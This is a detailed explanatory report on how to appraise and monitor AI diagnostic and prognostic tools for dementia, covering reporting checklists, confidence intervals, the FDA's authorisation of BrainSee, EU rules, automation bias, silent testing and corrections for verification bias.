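Kachmar, Mikhlin and colleagues (2026), in *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging*, separate the quality of a study's reporting from the quality of its design, which reviewers often confuse. Reporting guidelines help authors describe what they did, and bias tools help reviewers judge whether the design could have distorted the result. A study can be good in one respect and poor in the other.

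| Name | Latest version | What it covers | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| STARD-AI | 2025 | Diagnostic accuracy of AI tools | Reporting |
| TRIPOD+AI | 2024 | Developing or testing models that predict a condition or outcome | Reporting |
| CLAIM | 2024 | AI in medical imaging | Reporting |
| PROBAST+AI | 2025 | Developing or testing models that predict a condition or outcome | Judging bias |
| QUADAS-3 | 2026 | Individual estimates of diagnostic accuracy | Judging bias |

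For an MRI tool that detects dementia, STARD-AI covers the accuracy results and CLAIM, which has 44 items, covers how the researchers built the model. TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI suit a tool that estimates the risk that a person with MCI will progress to dementia. PROBAST+AI assesses a model's development and evaluation separately, and it covers data leakage and fairness.

QUADAS-3 replaced QUADAS-2 in February 2026. According to the University of Bristol, reviewers now judge each accuracy estimate separately instead of giving one rating to a whole study. They also begin by describing the ideal trial for their question, then compare the real study with it. Reviewers of Alzheimer's papers need separate ratings because many of these papers contain estimates of very different quality. Nicolae and Mocanu, for example, tested their three-way tool with brain volumes and again with cognitive scores,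 and a reviewer could rate the first result as sound and the second as biased by leakage.

Duan and colleagues say they rated nine studies of AI tools for PET scans with QUADAS-AI, but Kachmar and colleagues found only a 2021 announcement and a 2024 protocol for a tool by that name. Duan's team presumably used an unfinished or adapted version. They rated all nine studies at low risk of bias for patient selection, although at least two compared Alzheimer's dementia patients with healthy people. Reviewers using QUADAS-2 usually mark down that design.

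### Confidence intervals for each diagnosis

Tanzi and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals for accuracy and macro F1, but their main text gives none for the sensitivity for each class, which is less certain because it depends on fewer people. Readers can calculate the missing intervals from the confusion matrix.

The simplest method adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the sensitivity and n is the number of people with the diagnosis. It breaks down near 100%. If a tool finds 10 people out of 10, the formula gives an interval of 100% to 100%, as if ten cases could prove the tool perfect. Wilson's formula gives a more sensible 72% to 100%:

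interval = (p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n), where z = 1.96

The combined tool found 67 of 97 people with dementia, a sensitivity of 69%, with a 95% confidence interval of 59% to 77%. Narrowing the interval to about five percentage points on either side would require roughly 330 people with dementia, more than three times as many as the study had.

The sample size (n) must be the number of people. If the researchers had cut each scan into 100 slices and treated all 9,700 as independent cases, the confidence interval would have shrunk to about 68–70% without any new patients. According to *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026), a large comparison of interval methods, overly narrow intervals often lead to overconfidence. The FDA already requires companies that submit AI devices to report intervals.

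Uncertainty also matters when a paper claims its tool is better than others. In the MICCAI classification papers, the median gap in accuracy between the best and second-best methods was one percentage point, and the median test set had 500 images. Christodoulou and colleagues had enough information to analyse 43 of these papers. They estimated a chance of more than 5% that the second-best method was really as good or better in 86% of the papers, and a chance above 30% in 58%. They had to assume how often two models classify the same images correctly, but other plausible assumptions led to the same conclusion.

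Tanzi and colleagues reported their comparison better than most studies do. They used McNemar's test, which compares two tools using only the people whom one classified correctly and the other did not. The combined tool classified 619 people correctly and the strongest single model 591 (p = 0.04). If the two were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 4% of the time. They conclude that noise does not explain the improvement, which is a little strong for that p-value.

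### A model results table

These tables show what a study of a three-way tool could publish, with Tanzi and colleagues' combined tool as the example. The intervals use Wilson's formula.

| True diagnosis | People | Called normal | Called MCI | Called dementia | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitively normal | 512 (58%) | 429 | 74 | 9 | 84% (80–87%) | 68% (63–72%) |
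| MCI | 272 (31%) | 116 | 123 | 33 | 45% (39–51%) | 83% (80–86%) |
| Alzheimer's dementia | 97 (11%) | 3 | 27 | 67 | 69% (59–77%) | 95% (93–96%) |

| Entry | In this study | Errors it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | 881 people, each in only one of the five test groups | Leakage between slices or visits, and false precision |
| Reference standard | Clinical diagnosis recorded in ADNI | Treating a result for dementia as a result for amyloid |
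| Inputs | Scans, blood results, age and sex | Inputs that already contain the diagnosis |
| Decision rule | Highest weighted score, with weights fixed in advance | A threshold tuned on the test set |
| People left out | Anyone without a full set of scans and blood results | Accuracy measured only on convenient cases |
| Subgroups | Not among the main results | A threshold that suits one group and fails another |
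| Outside test | None, ADNI only | A tool that works only on data like its own |

The counts in the first table show which diagnosis the tool identifies poorly, here MCI, and which diagnoses it gives those patients instead. Readers can also use counts to check a paper. In Khan and colleagues' EEG study, group sizes did not match between tables, which is evidence that they may have swapped two labels.

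A study should report the share of people with each diagnosis, because the reliability of a tool's results depends on it. Suppose a memory clinic's patients are 20% cognitively normal, 50% MCI and 30% dementia, and the tool classifies each group as it did in ADNI. Out of every 100 patients, it would label about 17 normal people, 21 people with MCI and 1 person with dementia as normal. Only 43% of its "normal" results would be right, compared with 78% in the study, while 76% of its dementia results would be right, compared with 61%. These figures can't be calculated from a single averaged sensitivity.

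Research cohorts differ almost as much. *Privileged On-Policy Distillation for Calibrated Alzheimer's Diagnosis With Missing Modalities* (2026) reports that cognitively normal people account for 41% of the visits in ADNI, 73% in AIBL and 77% in OASIS-3. With the sensitivities in the table, the same tool would be 65% accurate on ADNI's mix of visits, 76% on AIBL's and 79% on OASIS-3's.

The same paper shows why a study should report its reference standard and its inputs separately. Its MCI group in OASIS-3 includes people whose doctors recorded "uncertain dementia" or "questionable impairment", which is broader than the formal definition of MCI. The researchers removed anti-dementia drugs from the medication lists they gave the model, because a prescription for one would largely reveal the diagnosis. They also split the 16,247 ADNI visits by person, setting aside 737 of the 3,685 participants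 for the final test.

The entry for people left out of a study is the easiest to overlook. Tanzi and colleagues included only people with every kind of data, which was reasonable because they wanted to compare four models on the same people. But few clinics give every patient a tau PET scan, and the study cannot show how the tool would perform without one.

Subgroup results will often be too uncertain to support conclusions on their own, but researchers should still publish the counts for each group so that others can pool them across studies.

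### Do checklists change anything?

There are reasonable objections to a forty-item checklist. It is long, authors often follow checklists badly, and completing one doesn't make a tool more accurate.

Vinay, Jodalli and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines*, reviewed 27 AI guidelines and named STARD-AI's length as a possible barrier to its use. They rated it highly, but this is weak evidence that it works, because they used an instrument for appraising clinical practice guidelines. On that instrument, TRIPOD+AI loses marks for not setting out the options for managing a health condition, which reporting guidelines aren't meant to do. Length is also a poor reason to leave out the matrix, which is the most useful part and has only nine numbers for a three-way tool.

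More evidence supports the objection that authors follow checklists badly. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction*, a review of 28 cancer-care studies, papers met 60% of the TRIPOD+AI items on average, and only 7 reported on class imbalance. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* found that no study justified its sample size and no machine-learning study reported how much its performance varied. Kachmar and colleagues cite an analysis in which authors often said they had followed CLAIM but did not supply a completed checklist.

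A checklist can show readers where a study falls short. In one STARD-AI checklist, for a tool that analyses sound recordings, the researchers left blank the rows for sample size, error and fairness analysis, study protocol, and availability of data and code. A reader can find those gaps in a minute, but finding them from the paper alone would take much longer.

Whether guidelines improve reporting is less clear. The audits measure how well papers match a checklist, but they do not compare authors who used it with authors who did not, and some of the papers presumably predate it. McGenity, Bossuyt and Treanor (2022), in *Reporting of Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Pathology Abstracts*, say the evidence suggests that guidelines can make reporting more complete, especially when researchers know about them. This seems plausible, but it is not a disinterested view, since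 Bossuyt later co-wrote STARD-AI. STARD-AI is little more than a year old, and no study of its effect seems to have appeared. A journal could run a good test by requiring a completed results table from a random half of its submissions and comparing the published papers from the two halves.

Better reporting can stop a clinic from choosing a bad tool, even though it does not improve the tool itself. Outsiders could question Moayedikia and Fin's kappa of 0.97 only because the paper also gave accuracy separately for people whose diagnoses the method already had. The studies that used the Kaggle images cannot be checked this way because nobody recorded which patient each slice came from.

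A more serious problem is that candid authors look worse. Tanzi and colleagues published every matrix and reported 70% accuracy, while less careful papers in the field report 99%. A voluntary checklist would not remove that disadvantage, but a journal could, at least among its own papers, by requiring the same table from every author.

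## How are authorised tools checked before and after clinics use them?

In the United States, a company needs FDA authorisation to sell software that helps diagnose Alzheimer's disease or predict its course, and the agency publishes a summary of each decision. BrainSee, made by the Californian company Darmiyan, estimates whether a person with memory-type (amnestic) MCI is likely to progress to Alzheimer's dementia within five years. The FDA authorised it in January 2024 through its De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The FDA's summary of that decision, which Innolitics' *BrainSee* reproduces, is fuller than most.

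BrainSee combines brain volumes from an MRI scan with the patient's age, sex, MMSE score and CDR score. It gives a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the patient resembles earlier patients who progressed. Darmiyan tested it on the records of 198 people from 27 North American sites and compared its scores with the diagnoses that panels of clinicians made over the following years.

| | Progressed within five years | Did not progress | Total |
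|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 50 | 86 | 3 | 89 |
| Score below 50 | 32 | 77 | 109 |
| Total | 118 | 80 | 198 |

Darmiyan's software had a sensitivity of 72.9% (95% confidence interval 64.9–80.9%) and a specificity of 96.3% (92.1–100%). The target was above 70% for each. Both estimates met it, but the lower end of the interval for sensitivity fell below 70%, and the FDA noted this shortfall. The agency accepted it because people with mild cognitive impairment who get a false negative will probably stay under a doctor's care, and because Darmiyan had tuned the software to avoid false positives.

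That reasoning fits poorly with how Darmiyan has described the product. A company executive told the news site Alzforum (*FDA Approves BrainSee, AI Software That Purportedly Predicts AD*) that BrainSee could be an initial screening test, after which patients with a low score could look for other explanations of their symptoms. But 32 of the 109 people with low scores (29%) went on to develop Alzheimer's dementia. If doctors had stopped following half of those 109, about 16 people who later developed dementia would have lost follow-up shortly before they needed it.

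### What does a score near 50 mean?

BrainSee has no indeterminate range. The FDA's summary classifies everyone on one side of 50 or the other, and it suggests a later reassessment for patients "at or near 50" without defining "near". Nobody with a known outcome was excluded for having a borderline score, so such exclusions can't have raised the sensitivity and specificity, as they did the headline figures for the Lumipulse blood test.

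How a doctor should interpret the score is less clear. The FDA calls it a similarity score, while Alzforum describes it as a probability, so that a score of 70 means a 70% chance of dementia within five years. If the scores were accurate probabilities, the 89 people who scored above 50 would have had an average score of about 97, because 97% of them progressed. This is possible, but the summary doesn't compare scores with observed risk, so it gives doctors no grounds for reading a score of 70 as a 70% risk.

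The FDA requires doctors to read the result alongside a standard neurological assessment. They must not base a patient's care on it alone or use it to make the initial diagnosis of MCI.

### The 209 people without an outcome

Darmiyan left out another 209 patients from the same sites, 51% of the 407 who met the study's criteria, because nobody knew whether they had progressed. Most had not completed five years of follow-up.

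Omitting the 209 people probably makes progression look more common than it was, because someone who stays stable must keep attending for five years to count as a non-converter, while someone who develops dementia after a year already has a known outcome. In the analysed group, 60% progressed. Among all 407, the share could be from 29% (if none of the 209 progressed) to 80% (if all of them did). If sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the positive and negative predictive values would be 89% and 90% at the lower end, and 99% and 47% at the upper end. The FDA's published values of 97% and 71% may therefore not apply in a clinic where a different share of patients progress.

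Sensitivity may also be slightly overestimated. People who left the study in the second year but would have progressed in the fourth or fifth are missing from the 118, and their disease was presumably milder and harder to detect at the start. The direction of any error in specificity is harder to guess.

The study also covered a narrower group than the patients BrainSee is authorised for. The FDA's indication covers people aged 55 to 95 with amnestic MCI. Participants in the study had to have impairment in at least two areas of thinking as well as poor memory, which seems to exclude people whose only problem is memory. The study also excluded people with a stroke, Parkinson's disease, a seizure disorder or a poor-quality scan.

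### What does the MRI add?

Nick Fox, a dementia researcher at University College London, told Alzforum that shrinkage of the hippocampus, which doctors have long known to predict progression, may be doing most of the work inside BrainSee. He also wanted peer-reviewed studies of its sensitivity and specificity. Darmiyan replied with a comparison in 409 people with amnestic MCI:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
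|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampal volume | 65.0% | 78.2% | 71.6% |
| BrainSee | 84.3% | 81.6% | 83.0% |

This is a gain over one measurement, but it only partly answers Fox's question, because BrainSee also uses two cognitive scores. A commenter from Stanford University guessed that an ordinary statistical model using hippocampal volume and the MMSE and CDR scores would come close to BrainSee. The commenter compared the 71.6% with BrainSee's sensitivity of 84.3%, but the matching figure is 83.0%. Neither Darmiyan's reply nor the FDA's summary reports a test of this guess, though one would be easy to run.

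The FDA's summary breaks the 198 people down by age, which allows a crude comparison with a rule that predicts progression for everyone aged 75 or over. That rule would have had a sensitivity of 58.5% and a specificity of 67.5%, a balanced accuracy of 63%. BrainSee's balanced accuracy was 84.6%, so it was clearly using more than age.

Darmiyan's figures for the 409 also differ from the FDA's in a way that would matter to patients. The balanced accuracies are nearly the same, but 18% of the people who did not progress got a false alarm in one group and 4% in the other, probably because of a different threshold or version of the software. A clinic would need to know which threshold or version it was buying.

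A second objection was that a blood test is easier for most patients than an MRI scan and detects Alzheimer's pathology with 90–95% accuracy. But detecting pathology is different from predicting decline. Darmiyan (2025) argues that about 40% of people with amnestic MCI and amyloid stay stable for at least five years or return to normal, so a test for amyloid cannot predict what will happen to a patient. This is a fair point, but it supports combining the two tests at least as much as choosing BrainSee. Kate Papp of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston similarly argued that no single test is likely to be the best predictor.

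### Special controls and the post-market study

A De Novo decision creates a category that later products can join, and the FDA attaches conditions to it, called special controls. A company selling software that predicts the progression of MCI must:

- test it on people who played no part in its development and who represent patients in ordinary practice
- report objective measures such as sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values
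- show that the intended users can operate it and interpret its output
- tell doctors how it was tested, whom it was trained on and for whom it may not work
- explain to patients what the result means and what could follow if it is wrong

The 70% target is not among these conditions, and applied only to BrainSee's own study.

The FDA also accepted limited evidence on the third condition. Fifteen doctors, all trained in assessing adults with cognitive impairment, worked through eight critical tasks in a simulation. Most completed them all, but three errors involved misunderstanding the output or the software's purpose. If three different doctors made those errors, the rate was one in five (confidence interval 7% to 45%). Darmiyan says that any licensed physician can prescribe BrainSee, often at the patient's first visit and without a specialist. These doctors may have less training than the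 15 in the test, and they would also have to diagnose amnestic MCI correctly as the first step.

The largest gap in the evidence was the narrow range of participants. Of the 198 people, 178 were White, 7 were Black and 7 were Asian. Only three of the Black participants progressed, so any sensitivity calculated for them could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. The FDA therefore required a study after authorisation, covering under-represented ethnic groups, people with less education, people with other illnesses and patients in community clinics. This study is also meant to record what happens to people who get a false result, which the original study could not show.

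Darmiyan announced in May 2025 that the FDA had approved the plan for a seven-year study. If the study runs to schedule, the results will arrive in about 2032, eight years after BrainSee went on sale. Some delay is unavoidable with a five-year outcome unless the company uses existing records. It plans to use several research collections, including ADNI, NACC and OASIS, along with community clinics and a study designed to include more diverse participants. The community data would be more informative because the FDA already had evidence on research volunteers.

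Outsiders may find it hard to follow the progress of the BrainSee study. FDA's *522 Postmarket Surveillance Studies Database* lists the post-market studies the agency has ordered under one section of the law. In June 2026 it had 21 active orders, 12 of them marked as delayed. None of the 21 was for BrainSee, though the agency may be tracking the study under a different requirement.

Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology Roundup of FDA News* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the FDA cleared NEXT-Cue, a possible competitor to BrainSee that also uses brain MRI to assess the chance of progression from MCI to Alzheimer's disease within five years. If the FDA placed it in BrainSee's category, its maker has to report the same four measures, and clinics could compare the two products at least roughly.

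### Other authorised dementia software

Far less information is public about most authorised products. Carey's *Data transparency is lacking for FDA-cleared Alzheimer's AI technology* describes an audit by Krista Chen of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues. They found 24 AI devices for dementia that the FDA authorised between 2015 and 2024 and looked for the data behind each one in the FDA's summaries and in journals.

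| What the auditors looked for | Devices (of 24) |
|---|---|
| Training data described in the FDA summary | 10 |
| Training data described in a journal article | 5 |
| Test on outside data in the FDA summary | 2 |
| Test on outside data in a journal article | 10 |
| No training or test data in either place | 12 |

Race and ethnicity were rarely reported. For 23 of the devices, the auditors found incomplete information about the participants and no explanation for the gaps.

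Part of the reason is that 22 of the 24 came through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Another part is that 20 of the 24 products measure the volume of brain structures on MRI. These products do not make a diagnosis, so their makers have no sensitivity or specificity for Alzheimer's disease to report.

Recent clearances follow the same pattern. RegDataLab's *510(k) K252496* shows that in January 2026 the FDA cleared Neurophet AQUA AD Plus, which measures brain changes relevant to Alzheimer's disease on MRI, as automated image-processing software. The FDA's August 2026 letter on NeuroQuant PET, in Innolitics' *NeuroQuant PET*, classes that product as a system for managing and processing medical images. However, Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Cortechs.ai's NeuroQuant PET* (2026) describes it as an aid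 to interpreting PET scans for cognitive impairment.

The doctor then has to interpret the measurement. Suppose the software reports that a patient's hippocampus is at the 4th percentile for their age, and the doctor treats anything below the 5th percentile as a sign of Alzheimer's disease. By definition, about 5% of the healthy people in the reference group fall below that cutoff, so its specificity against healthy people is about 95%. Its sensitivity could be high or low, and so could its specificity against other diseases that shrink the hippocampus. The software's clearance covers only the measurement, so the doctor's cutoff may not have been tested.

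The Hospitalist (2021) reported the clearance of CognICA, a five-minute cognitive test on an iPad, and quoted the company's claims that it is highly sensitive to early impairment and has no cultural or educational bias. The company would need subgroup results to support the claim about bias.

### What do the FDA and the EU require?

Neither sets a general minimum accuracy for dementia software. In the United States, the binding requirements for a product are mostly the special controls for its category, though the FDA can ask for more in individual cases. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*, a consultancy's review, describes one authorisation for which the agency required sensitivity and specificity, an analysis of subgroups, and evidence that doctors did better with the tool than without it. Of these, BrainSee's summary contains only sensitivity and specificity.

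The FDA has also recommended reporting on demographic groups, in its machine learning principles and in 2025 draft guidance, but guidance does not bind companies. Chen said at a 2025 conference that it was still unknown whether anyone had enforced these practices.

Sensitivity and specificity figures apply only to the version of a tool that was tested, so a clinic would have reason to check a tool again after an update. A company generally needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since a 2022 change in the law, it can instead ask the FDA to approve a plan for future updates in advance, stating what will change and how it will test each new version. In the second quarter of 2026, Innolitics counted 12 AI devices that returned to the FDA through the "Special 510(k)", a shorter route for companies changing their own products. The changes included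 a new mammography model and the extension of a brain-scan tool to adolescents.

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires an independent body to assess most diagnostic software before sale. The manufacturer decides how much clinical evidence is needed, must justify that decision, and must collect data after sale. But the regulation requires a public summary of clinical performance only for implants and the highest-risk devices, so a European clinic may find less published evidence about a dementia tool than an American clinic would.

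The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 adds more specific duties. Instructions for high-risk systems, which include most diagnostic AI, must state the system's accuracy, how it was measured and, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people. The Act also lets a company have planned updates assessed in advance. These rules do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act set August 2027 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it by up to a year.

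### What happens when doctors use the tools?

A test of software alone, like BrainSee's, doesn't show whether doctors make better decisions with it. Radiologists who used StateViewer made better decisions on one pair of diagnoses that are hard to tell apart, but clinicians who used PredictND in several European clinics became more confident without becoming significantly more accurate.

There is better evidence for a related task, detecting the brain swelling and small bleeds that anti-amyloid drugs can cause. *Artificial Intelligence Assistive Software Tool for Automated Detection and Quantification of Amyloid-Related Imaging Abnormalities* (Sima et al., 2024) reports a study in which 16 radiologists read 199 cases with and without software. With the software, sensitivity rose from 71% to 87% for swelling and from 69% to 79% for bleeds, and specificity stayed above 80%. The AUC for swelling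 rose much less, from 0.83 to 0.87, which suggests that the radiologists became more willing to report an abnormality as well as better at recognising one. Some extra false alarms may be acceptable if radiologists miss fewer cases of a side effect that can be dangerous.

Wrong output from an AI tool can lower clinicians' accuracy as much as correct output raises it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, the radiologists were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave written cases to 457 clinicians. Their accuracy was 73% without help, rose by about 3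 percentage points with a good model, and fell by about 11 with a deliberately biased one. Showing the clinicians how the biased model had reached its answer did not restore their accuracy.

Neither study involved dementia, and the effect could be weaker among neurologists who know their patients well. It could also be stronger, because a doctor who trusts a wrong five-year forecast may never find out, and so may not learn when to distrust the tool. A radiologist who wrongly dismisses a tumour may find out within months. The FDA lists over-reliance on BrainSee's output as a risk, and depends on labelling and the usability test to reduce it.

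A randomised trial would provide stronger evidence. In breast screening, the Swedish MASAI trial assigned more than 100,000 women to screening with or without AI support, and found higher sensitivity with AI (80.5% against 73.8%) at the same specificity. No comparable trial of an AI tool for diagnosing dementia seems to exist. A dementia trial could be much smaller, because Alzheimer's disease is far more common in a memory clinic than breast cancer is in screening. Every participant would need the same reference test, whatever the tool's result, and the trial should record each doctor's opinion before and after they see the output.

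### Silent testing and monitoring

Before relying on a tool, a clinic can run its own small check through silent testing, in which the software analyses real patients as they arrive but doctors do not see the results. The doctors diagnose as usual, and the clinic later compares their diagnoses with the software's results. Because the software cannot influence the diagnosis or the choice of who gets a PET scan, this comparison is much less biased than one made after the tool is in use. Silent testing also reveals practical failures, such as scans the software rejects or cognitive scores that nobody entered.

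How long silent testing takes depends on what the tool predicts. Suppose a clinic tests a tool that predicts amyloid, and sees ten suitable patients a week, half of whom have it. After 20 weeks, the clinic would have 100 people with amyloid. If the tool found 80 of them, the confidence interval for sensitivity would run from 71% to 87%, which is narrow enough to reveal a serious failure but not a small one. For a five-year forecast like BrainSee's, silent testing would take five years. It is more practical to run the software on stored scans from patients the clinic first saw at least five years ago, though those who stopped attending will again be missing.

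Once doctors can see a tool's results, the clinic can still monitor how many patients test positive without knowing anyone's true diagnosis. If 38 of every 100 patients usually test positive, chance alone will rarely push the count outside about 28 to 48. A month with 22 positives among 100 patients would justify a closer look, especially after a new scanner or a software update. The count alone is not enough to tell whether the tool or the patients changed. Rerunning the updated software on a fixed set of old scans can help separate the two, because the patients are the same each time.

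### Why routine results mislead

Monitoring a tool's accuracy using only the diagnoses a clinic confirms distorts both its sensitivity and specificity, because doctors order a PET scan or lumbar puncture far more often after a positive result than after a negative one. This is called verification bias.

Suppose 400 of 1,000 patients have the condition, and all 1,000 are tested with a tool that has a true sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 90%. Doctors then check the diagnosis in 90% of the patients who test positive and 20% of those who test negative.

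| | Everyone: condition | Everyone: no condition | Confirmed: condition | Confirmed: no condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool positive | 320 | 60 | 288 | 54 |
| Tool negative | 80 | 540 | 16 | 108 |

The tool misses one in five people with the condition, but the clinic would not see this from the 466 people with a confirmed diagnosis. Among them, sensitivity appears to be 95% (288 of 304) and specificity 67% (108 of 162), so the clinic would conclude that the tool misses almost nobody and raises far too many false alarms. If the clinic responded by raising the threshold, the tool would miss more people.

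The predictive values come out right. Among confirmed patients, 288 of 342 positive results (84%) and 108 of 124 negative results (87%) are correct, the same shares as among all 1,000. This gives a way to correct the other two figures, which is to divide each count by the share of people with that result whom the doctors confirmed:

true positives = 288 ÷ 0.9 = 320; false positives = 54 ÷ 0.9 = 60

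false negatives = 16 ÷ 0.2 = 80; true negatives = 108 ÷ 0.2 = 540

Sensitivity is then 320 out of 400, or 80%, and specificity is 540 out of 600, or 90%. Begg and Greenes published this correction in 1983. It assumes that, among people with the same result from the tool, doctors were equally likely to check the diagnosis whether or not the person had the condition.

Doctors often break that assumption for a good reason: they send patients with negative results for a scan if they seem to be getting worse. Suppose doctors still check 124 of the 620 negatives, but because they choose well, 40 of those patients turn out to have the condition instead of 16. The corrected number of missed cases is then 40 ÷ 0.2 = 200, although the true number is 80, and the corrected sensitivity falls to 62%. The uncorrected figure would have been 88%. The true sensitivity lies between the two, but the clinic can't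 tell where. If the records show what prompted each scan, such as age or a falling MMSE score, the clinic can apply the correction separately within each group of similar patients. This helps only to the extent that the records are complete.

The more reliable remedy is to do confirmatory tests on a random sample of people with negative results, regardless of how ill they seem. With a sample of 124 people, 16 of whom have the condition, the clinic could estimate the tool's sensitivity at roughly 72% to 86%. Some patients will refuse a scan or lumbar puncture they do not otherwise need, and if they differ from those who agree, part of the bias returns. Patients would accept a blood test more readily, but its errors would affect the estimate.
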